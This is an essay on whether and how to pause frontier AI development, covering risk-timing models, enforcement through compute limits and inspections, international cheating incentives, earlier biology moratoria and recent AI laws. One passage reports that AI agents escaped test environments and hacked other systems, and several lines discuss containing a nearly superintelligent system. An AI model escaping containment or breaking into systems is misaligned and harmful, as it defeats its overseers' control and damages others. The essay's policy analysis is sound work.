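If causes other than AI carried a 1 percent annual risk of existential catastrophe, the risk over a century would be 63 percent. Few published estimates are that high, but the annual risk might briefly reach 1 percent if AI just short of superintelligence made biological weapons easy to produce. Bostrom thinks the world is more likely to become more dangerous than safer around that point. A one-year pause at 1 percent a year adds as much background risk as a ten-year pause at 0.1 percent, so to offset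 that risk, the shorter pause must reduce AI risk by the same amount in a tenth of the time.

### How long to wait

The test above compares one pause with none. It can also show how long a pause should last if safety improves at a known rate. Bostrom gives the rule from earlier work: wait until the chance of a successful launch is growing, proportionally, no faster than the background hazard. If the transition risk falls at a continuous rate *r* and the hazard is *h* a year, this means launching when the transition risk has fallen to

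*p* = *h* / (*h* + *r*)

Suppose the transition risk starts at 10 percent and safety research removes a tenth of what remains each year, so that *r* is about 0.105. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the best time to launch is after about 22 years, when the transition risk has fallen to 0.9 percent. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, the best time is after about 16 months, when the transition risk has fallen to 8.7 percent. If research stops producing results, *r* is zero and waiting longer only adds risk.

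Bostrom's own calculations favour much shorter delays because he counts only people alive today. His background hazard is therefore the ordinary death rate, which he sets at 2.5 percent a year. Under his formula, with the same rate of safety progress, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to about 19 percent. That means waiting about nine years if the risk starts at 50 percent, and launching at once if it starts at 10 percent. Minimising existential risk would require a 22-year wait in the second case. Both calculations can be correct, because deaths from old age shorten people's lives without endangering humanity.

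Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant rate. He expects moderate progress until systems capable of becoming superintelligent exist, very fast progress for some weeks or months once researchers can study such systems, and slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The argument for a late pause doesn't require counting only people now alive, but it does assume that the fast progress will happen and that developers can contain the system while they study it.

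In a note accompanying the paper, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyse timing from the standpoint of existential risk, but left that for future work that "might never get done". A reader on LessWrong complained that people would quote the paper to support acceleration even though it ignored nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the paper's standpoint as correct, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. That is a reasonable defence of the paper, but anyone who uses its numbers to oppose a pause also has to explain why future generations shouldn't count.

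### Whether the danger would ever end

All these calculations assume that superintelligence, or something else, would eventually make the world safe. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts we have good reason to believe in such a "time of perils" followed by safety. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, presents Thorstad's argument as a challenge to the enormous value some people place on reducing existential risk. If the risk stays at 20 percent per century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries. Eliminating this century's risk would then add one more century on average, which is valuable but far less than the billions of years Bostrom's early calculation relied on.

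Thorstad also criticised Aschenbrenner's 2020 model for treating consumption as the source of danger, when many of the worst risks seem to come from new technology. People could consume less and still build a dangerous pathogen. In the newer model, the hazard depends on both technology and consumption, and rises as technology advances unless people give up a larger share of what they could consume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this version withstands his criticism. They also grant his broader complaint that others had mostly asserted the time of perils without defending it. Their model shows how such a period could arise, but it can't show that safety spending will be as effective as they assume.

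Thorstad's doubt favors a pause, because the less a successful superintelligence would reduce the background hazard, the less risk we add by waiting for it. Suppose a successful launch left that hazard unchanged. The world would face the same hazard over the next ten years with or without the pause, so the pause would lower the risk over any period that included the delayed launch whenever *p*₁ was below *p*₀. If superintelligence removed half of the hazard, only that half would count against the pause. With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and *p*₀ at 10 percent, the transition risk would then have to fall below about 9.5 percent, rather than the 9.1 percent required if superintelligence removed the whole hazard. The argument for hurrying because AI will protect humanity from other dangers therefore depends more on optimism about superintelligence than the argument for a pause does.

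Forum readers raised a different problem with the 2020 model. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3* asks what would happen if the risk depended on how fast technology changes, and whether it makes sense to treat nuclear weapons as a consumption good. *Book Review* considers the argument mostly true of static risks and less true of transition risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since added transition risk to their model, and the effect of speed became ambiguous, which largely supports the critics. People who fear superintelligence mainly fear the transition to it, so the growth models' strongest results concern the kind of risk that matters less in the argument about pausing.

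### How much risk the benefits could justify

Society could weigh the chance of catastrophe against AI's benefits instead of simply minimising it. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) asks how long society should run an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. In his simplest example, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls in proportion to wealth (γ = 1), it is best to run the AI for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If it falls faster (γ = 2), it is best to stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 percent. Bostrom notes that the acceptable risk rises greatly if AI also reduces mortality.

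The difference arises because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. By Jones's figures, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. If γ is 2, even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth more valuable than it is now, so it would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of immediate extinction. If γ is 1, utility has no ceiling, and a large enough increase in wealth could justify almost any risk.

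Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a planner who cares about human welfare and must decide whether to build AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might choose not to build the AI if the risk couldn't be eliminated. If utility can grow without limit, the planner might build the AI despite the risk, as in Jones's example, but would still pay a lot for safety. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe. That conclusion would hold with or without a pause, since governments can fund safety research while companies continue training.

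A planner who refuses to build the AI still faces the other dangers, and how much they matter depends on how the planner values the future. Suppose the planner discounts future welfare by 2 percent a year, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner do in their simulation, and welfare would otherwise stay constant. A permanent background hazard of 0.1 percent a year then reduces the value of the future by about 5 percent, while an immediate 10 percent chance of extinction from building the AI reduces it by 10 percent. Refusing forever could therefore be the better choice if the AI's benefits were modest. A planner who gives all generations equal weight would find permanent refusal harder to accept, because it would end in catastrophe unless people found another way to reduce the hazard. But that planner has the strongest reason to accept a ten-year delay, which at the same hazard lowers the chance of reaching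 a safe future by about 1 percent.

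## What a pause demands of institutions and what it can give them

The pause in those calculations is assumed to last the full ten years. A real pause would last only as long as governments enforced it, and critics of pausing expect those same governments to decay. Critics who think institutions are crumbling can't also be confident that a ban would last a century, because a state that can barely run its courts will struggle to inspect data centres. Supporters have a similar problem if they say legislatures are too slow to cope with AI, because they are proposing to give those legislatures one of the hardest enforcement jobs they have ever had.

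### What enforcement needs

The most detailed plan is in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. Under his plan, states would ban training runs above a set amount of computation and move all large clusters of AI chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor. They would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models, provided none of them could cause a catastrophe or help build a model that could.

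The plan concentrates on training because training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, and inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips. But anyone with a copy of the model can run it on a few. If a dangerous model already existed, inspectors would have to watch every machine able to run it, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

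| What a halt needs | What could undermine it | How hard Barnett thinks it would be to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of where existing chips are | Smuggling, and sales to many small buyers | Difficult |
| Few chip factories to watch | The spread of manufacturing equipment to more countries | Difficult |
| A training limit low enough to exclude dangerous models | Better algorithms | Almost impossible |
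| No dangerous model in existence | A company trains one before the halt | Almost impossible |
| Public support | Growing dependence on AI | Difficult |
| Inspections across borders | Governments refuse them | Reversible |
| Credible penalties | Leaders are unwilling to punish violators | Reversible |

Barnett thinks governments could recover from a refusal of inspections or a loss of resolve, but could hardly ever undo an advance in algorithms. If he is right, weakened institutions are a less lasting threat to a pause than technical progress, since a later government can repair an inspectorate but can't make researchers forget a method. He may be too hopeful about trust between states, which a war could destroy for a generation.

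Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and inspectors can reliably find any cluster of more than 100. Developers could train the model on an undetected cluster after about six years at the 3-fold rate, or about 20 months at the 60-fold rate. Both rates come from years of unrestricted research, so a pause that slowed research would lengthen these times. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the level at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". A regulator who never lowered a limit would commit a version of the safe stasis fallacy, because the same limit would permit increasingly dangerous models each year.

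### Whether rivals would keep an agreement

The economist Li Gan has modelled an agreement between two rival countries that can each gain by cheating. In the main example from Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and a secret advance that the rival doesn't answer is worth 3.2. Let *q* be the chance that the rival discovers the cheating in time and restarts its own programme. Cheating doesn't pay if

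2.5 ≥ 1 × *q* + 3.2 × (1 − *q*)

which is true when *q* is at least about 32 percent. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every cheat, but they do have to catch them before the cheating country overtakes its rival.

That deadline gets shorter during the pause. In the model, the weaker country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. But computing power keeps doubling every six months while both countries wait, so a secret programme started one year into the pause needs only 8.6 months, and one started after two years needs 5.7. Inspectors have to work faster to achieve the same 32 percent, and faster inspection costs more. After about 19 months, the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of inspection extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it prevents the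 agreement from starting.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs as illustrations, so the dates aren't forecasts. They also change a great deal with the assumptions. If a race is as deadly as in the scenario that supplied many of the model's numbers, neither country can credibly threaten to resume racing until safety research has made a race more survivable. The agreement then works only between about month 6 and month 10. But the reason for the deadline doesn't depend on these figures. Each country has less and less time to catch the other cheating, even though neither country's best model improves during the pause.

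In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, doubts that cheating on a pause has to be tempting. He imagines a country that faces a 50 percent chance of extinction if it rushes ahead alone, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither does. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the country's own risk of extinction. Suppose the country values extinction at 0, a world it dominates at 1, a world its rival dominates at *v*, and a shared world halfway between the last two. If the rival holds back, the country does better by holding back too when 0.9 × (1 + *v*) / 2 is greater than 0.5, which is true for any *v* above about 0.11. A government would therefore cheat only if it thought its rival's victory almost as bad as extinction.

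Whether Gan's or Carlsmith's payoffs are closer to the truth depends largely on what leaders believe. As Carlsmith acknowledges, a government that considers the danger imaginary will want to race whatever its rival does. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, sees little American interest in any AI treaty. According to Chatham House (2026), a foreign-policy institute in London, lasting international rules more often follow disasters than foresight. Chernobyl led to agreement on nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 to new rules for banks. But the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites under the START treaties, even though they did not trust each other and there had been no nuclear war.

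### Short, conditional and indefinite pauses

A pause of a few months could work without controls on research. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He thinks a large coalition could probably hold a pause for at least a few years, but doubts that it could hold one for decades. Most of the risks of stasis described in earlier sections take decades to grow, so they are most likely to affect long pauses, which are also the hardest to enforce.

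A conditional pause needs someone to decide when developers have met the condition. *Mitigating pause failures*, by the campaign group PauseAI, proposes resuming when people can build provably safe AI. Carlsmith warns against standards as high as formal proof, because waiting also has risks. Within one country, a regulator could examine a company's confidential safety case, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft. An international body would find this harder, since each country would suspect the reviewers of passing its secrets to rivals. Institutional erosion would matter most in these decisions, because a regulator under the companies' influence might approve a dangerous model, while one that feared blame might never approve any.

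In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), Manheim wrote that nobody could yet monitor an immediate temporary pause, let alone enforce it, and that a halt by one company or country would favour the least responsible developers. He proposed a multilateral body that would relax its rules for each type of system as experts became satisfied that it was safe. Until then, he wanted every country to pass a law banning, from 2025, any system larger than GPT-4 that an international regulator had not reviewed. No country passed such a law, and no such regulator exists.

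Six days later Manheim published a second essay, *How could a moratorium fail?*, in the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate* (2023). A moratorium could fail because countries never agree to it, because they agree and then cheat, or because it stays in force after the reason for it has gone. By the end of the debate he accepted that a full moratorium would be harder to agree on than he had argued. He was not convinced that a restriction everyone considered pointless would last indefinitely.

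He is probably right about restrictions that everyone considers pointless, but a ban can survive even if it benefits only a few people. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because of lobbying by the dairy industry, according to Sandberg in *Differential Technology Development*. Companies that already sold the best permitted AI models could likewise lobby to keep a ban on stronger models, since it would protect them from new competitors. This applies Olson's theory of organised interests to the pause itself. A fixed expiry date would give some protection against such lobbying.

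### What accumulates during a pause

Bostrom worried that AI could advance explosively after a pause, because chips and algorithms would have kept improving in the meantime. If computing power doubled every six months, a two-year pause would leave developers with 16 times as much. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the same chips would do nine times as much, so the largest possible training run would be effectively 144 times as big. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that pausing and then removing all limits would make a sudden jump more likely.

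One commenter on Belrose's essay accepted this but objected that nobody was proposing to remove all the limits at once. In the example above, effective computing power grows 12-fold a year. If a regulator raised the limit at that rate after the pause, progress would be no faster than before, and the backlog would stay unused for as long as the limit held. That answers the worry about a planned ending, but if the pause collapsed because one country cheated or a new government withdrew, developers could use the whole backlog immediately.

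A pause would also slow the accumulation of chips and algorithmic improvements. Companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, although they would still need many to serve customers, and researchers would have fewer large experiments to learn from. If growth in both fell by half on a logarithmic scale, the two-year backlog would be 12-fold instead of 144-fold.

Supporters add that safety knowledge accumulates too. In Gan's model, which allows for growth in computing power, a 12-month pause by both countries still cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent. But in the model, the speed at which developers take a step in capability affects its danger only by changing how much safety researchers have learned by then. The model therefore leaves out much of what critics fear about a sudden jump. The result also depends on the assumption that the first country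 to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause rises from 7 to 79 percent.

### Whether enforcement concentrates power

Belrose also argued that a pause would be harmful even if it worked, because the global institutions needed to enforce it would "unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny". Toner's objection to concentrated control is a milder form of the same concern.

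The best-known argument for such control is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things almost everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones.

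Bostrom illustrates this by asking what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen from ordinary materials. Sandberg also thinks humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons need rare materials and expensive facilities. If kitchen bombs were possible, a few murderous people among billions could destroy city after city unless police stopped every one of them beforehand. Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" that might stop them, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software searches the recordings for suspicious activity, and officials respond. He says a vulnerable world might need such a system but acknowledges that it could lead to oppression.

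Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, expects surveillance to increase risk by default. A government that can see every attempt to build a bomb can also see every attempt to organise an opposition, and a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow might count as an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's own definition. The possibility of institutional erosion strengthens this criticism, because even a trustworthy government would pass the surveillance system on to successors who might not be.

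Limits on AI training don't currently need anything like this, because inspectors would only have to watch a limited number of large data centres. PauseAI would ban only the largest general models and doesn't propose to centralise development in one organisation. Carlsmith points out that a domestic regulator can stop a project without controlling any AI itself, as the American aviation authority certifies aircraft without building them.

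He is more worried about international enforcement, which has no neutral party to do that job and might be taken over by a single project or a dominant military power. To be confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms, the enforcers would need surveillance that he finds frightening in itself. As dangerous models need less computation, inspectors would also have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, and AI would come to resemble the kitchen bomb. So people who fear tyranny have much more reason to oppose an indefinite pause than a short one. But unrestricted research would bring the same problem sooner, and governments might then demand the surveillance anyway.

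### What earlier moratoria built

Biologists have paused dangerous research several times. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. These experiments would have given bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from animal viruses. Scientists seem to have complied almost everywhere. In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace most of the moratorium with safety precautions that were stricter for experiments with a higher estimated risk.

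The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months but produced institutions that lasted much longer. The US National Institutes of Health set up an advisory committee in October 1974 and in June 1976 issued guidelines that its grant recipients had to follow. Researchers also developed a weakened strain of *E. coli* that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. As the experiments proved safer than people had feared, the agency relaxed the guidelines. Scientists used recombinant DNA to produce human insulin in 1978, so the pause doesn't seem to have delayed medical progress much.

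The American pause on gain-of-function research, which makes a virus more infectious or deadly in order to study it, went less well. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting about a year. In October 2014, after accidents involving anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous in mammals. It planned to keep the pause until it had a new policy, but set no end date. Officials soon exempted several projects, including work on animals needed to test MERS treatments.

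The government used the time to commission a long assessment of risks and benefits and to consult its biosecurity advisers. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after three years, and created a committee to review the riskiest proposals, but this review process did not settle the matter. The committee examined only three projects in its first few years, and in 2023 the advisers recommended a much broader system. In May 2025 a presidential order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again.

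Both pauses were easier to arrange than an AI pause would be. In 1974 only a few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public grants, and nobody was yet making much money from the technique. Sandberg's wider survey suggests that bans work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide and enforce. Frontier AI currently needs such facilities, but many people clearly want it, and a single authority can decide and enforce only within its own country. But Sandberg also finds that research and commercial products are easier to restrict than technologies people already have, because most scientists and companies obey the law.

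The biological cases give little support to the fear that any pause will become permanent, though they show that an open-ended pause can last much longer than expected. They also suggest that a pause accomplishes more when its participants have a specific rule to write and a deadline for writing it.

### Laws made without a pause

Institutions have also started adapting to AI while its development continues. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for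 a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

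Lawmakers have responded to AI faster than they did to social media. California's law took effect about three years after ChatGPT appeared, while Australia's age limit for social media took effect about 15 years after Instagram's launch. But the American laws mostly require companies to disclose information, and none of them stops a company from training a stronger model. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's yearly revenue. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the European law's research exemption covers internal testing. If they are right, the law doesn't apply at the stage when a system might first escape control.

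These laws would still be useful in a pause. Barnett recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents, protection for whistleblowers and outside audits as preparation for a halt that governments might later want. Legislatures have enacted several of these measures without halting anything, so society can begin to govern AI without stopping it first. A pause might reduce the pressure to legislate, because alarming new models help keep AI on the political agenda. Yet the campaign for a pause may have encouraged this legislation. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the open letter had made it more normal to express deep fears about AI, and that the debate had increased public unease.

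### Protective technology first

Manheim wrote that someone who accepted his argument might support, among other strategies, differential technological development, which means developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, and Nielsen quotes Bostrom's 2019 definition, which emphasizes technologies that raise or reduce existential risk. Sandberg traces the idea to the Mohists of ancient China, who tried to make wars of conquest impractical by teaching cities to defend themselves.

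The strategy works by changing the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and the protection against it in 15, which leaves people exposed for five years. Halting all technology for a decade moves the dates to 20 and 25 years, so people are still exposed for five years. Doubling the speed of everything moves the dates to 5 and 7.5 years, which halves the exposure. Delaying the danger by two years and bringing the protection forward by three makes both arrive in year 12, which eliminates the exposure.

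Sandberg distinguishes three kinds of protection: improvements that make a technology itself safer (such as capturing the carbon from a power station), defences against it, and safer substitutes. For AI, these could include better methods of controlling models, stronger computer security, and specialised systems that do useful work without general intelligence. A pause on frontier training that allowed all this research to continue would be a form of differential development.

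It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen notes that a shield against nuclear missiles could make a country more willing to strike first, because it would have less to fear from retaliation. In 2002 Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, since it could help with other dangers. Few people who worry about AI would put it on that list today. Nielsen thinks independent people with different views should regularly review the assessment of any technology, though he accepts that some cases are clear, such as flame-retardant building materials.

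Research can also serve both safety and commerce. Methods for training language models to follow instructions came partly from work on AI safety, and they made chatbots much easier to sell. Nielsen adds that relying on technology to solve the problems technology creates shifts power towards the people who understand it and leaves everyone else more dependent on them.

Slowing dangerous work requires much the same inspections and agreements as a pause, while speeding up protective work mostly requires money, which one government can provide without its rivals' consent. Someone who doubts that states can enforce a pause therefore still has a reason to support protective research. But if the protection takes 15 years even with generous funding and the danger arrives in 10, states will also have to slow the dangerous work.
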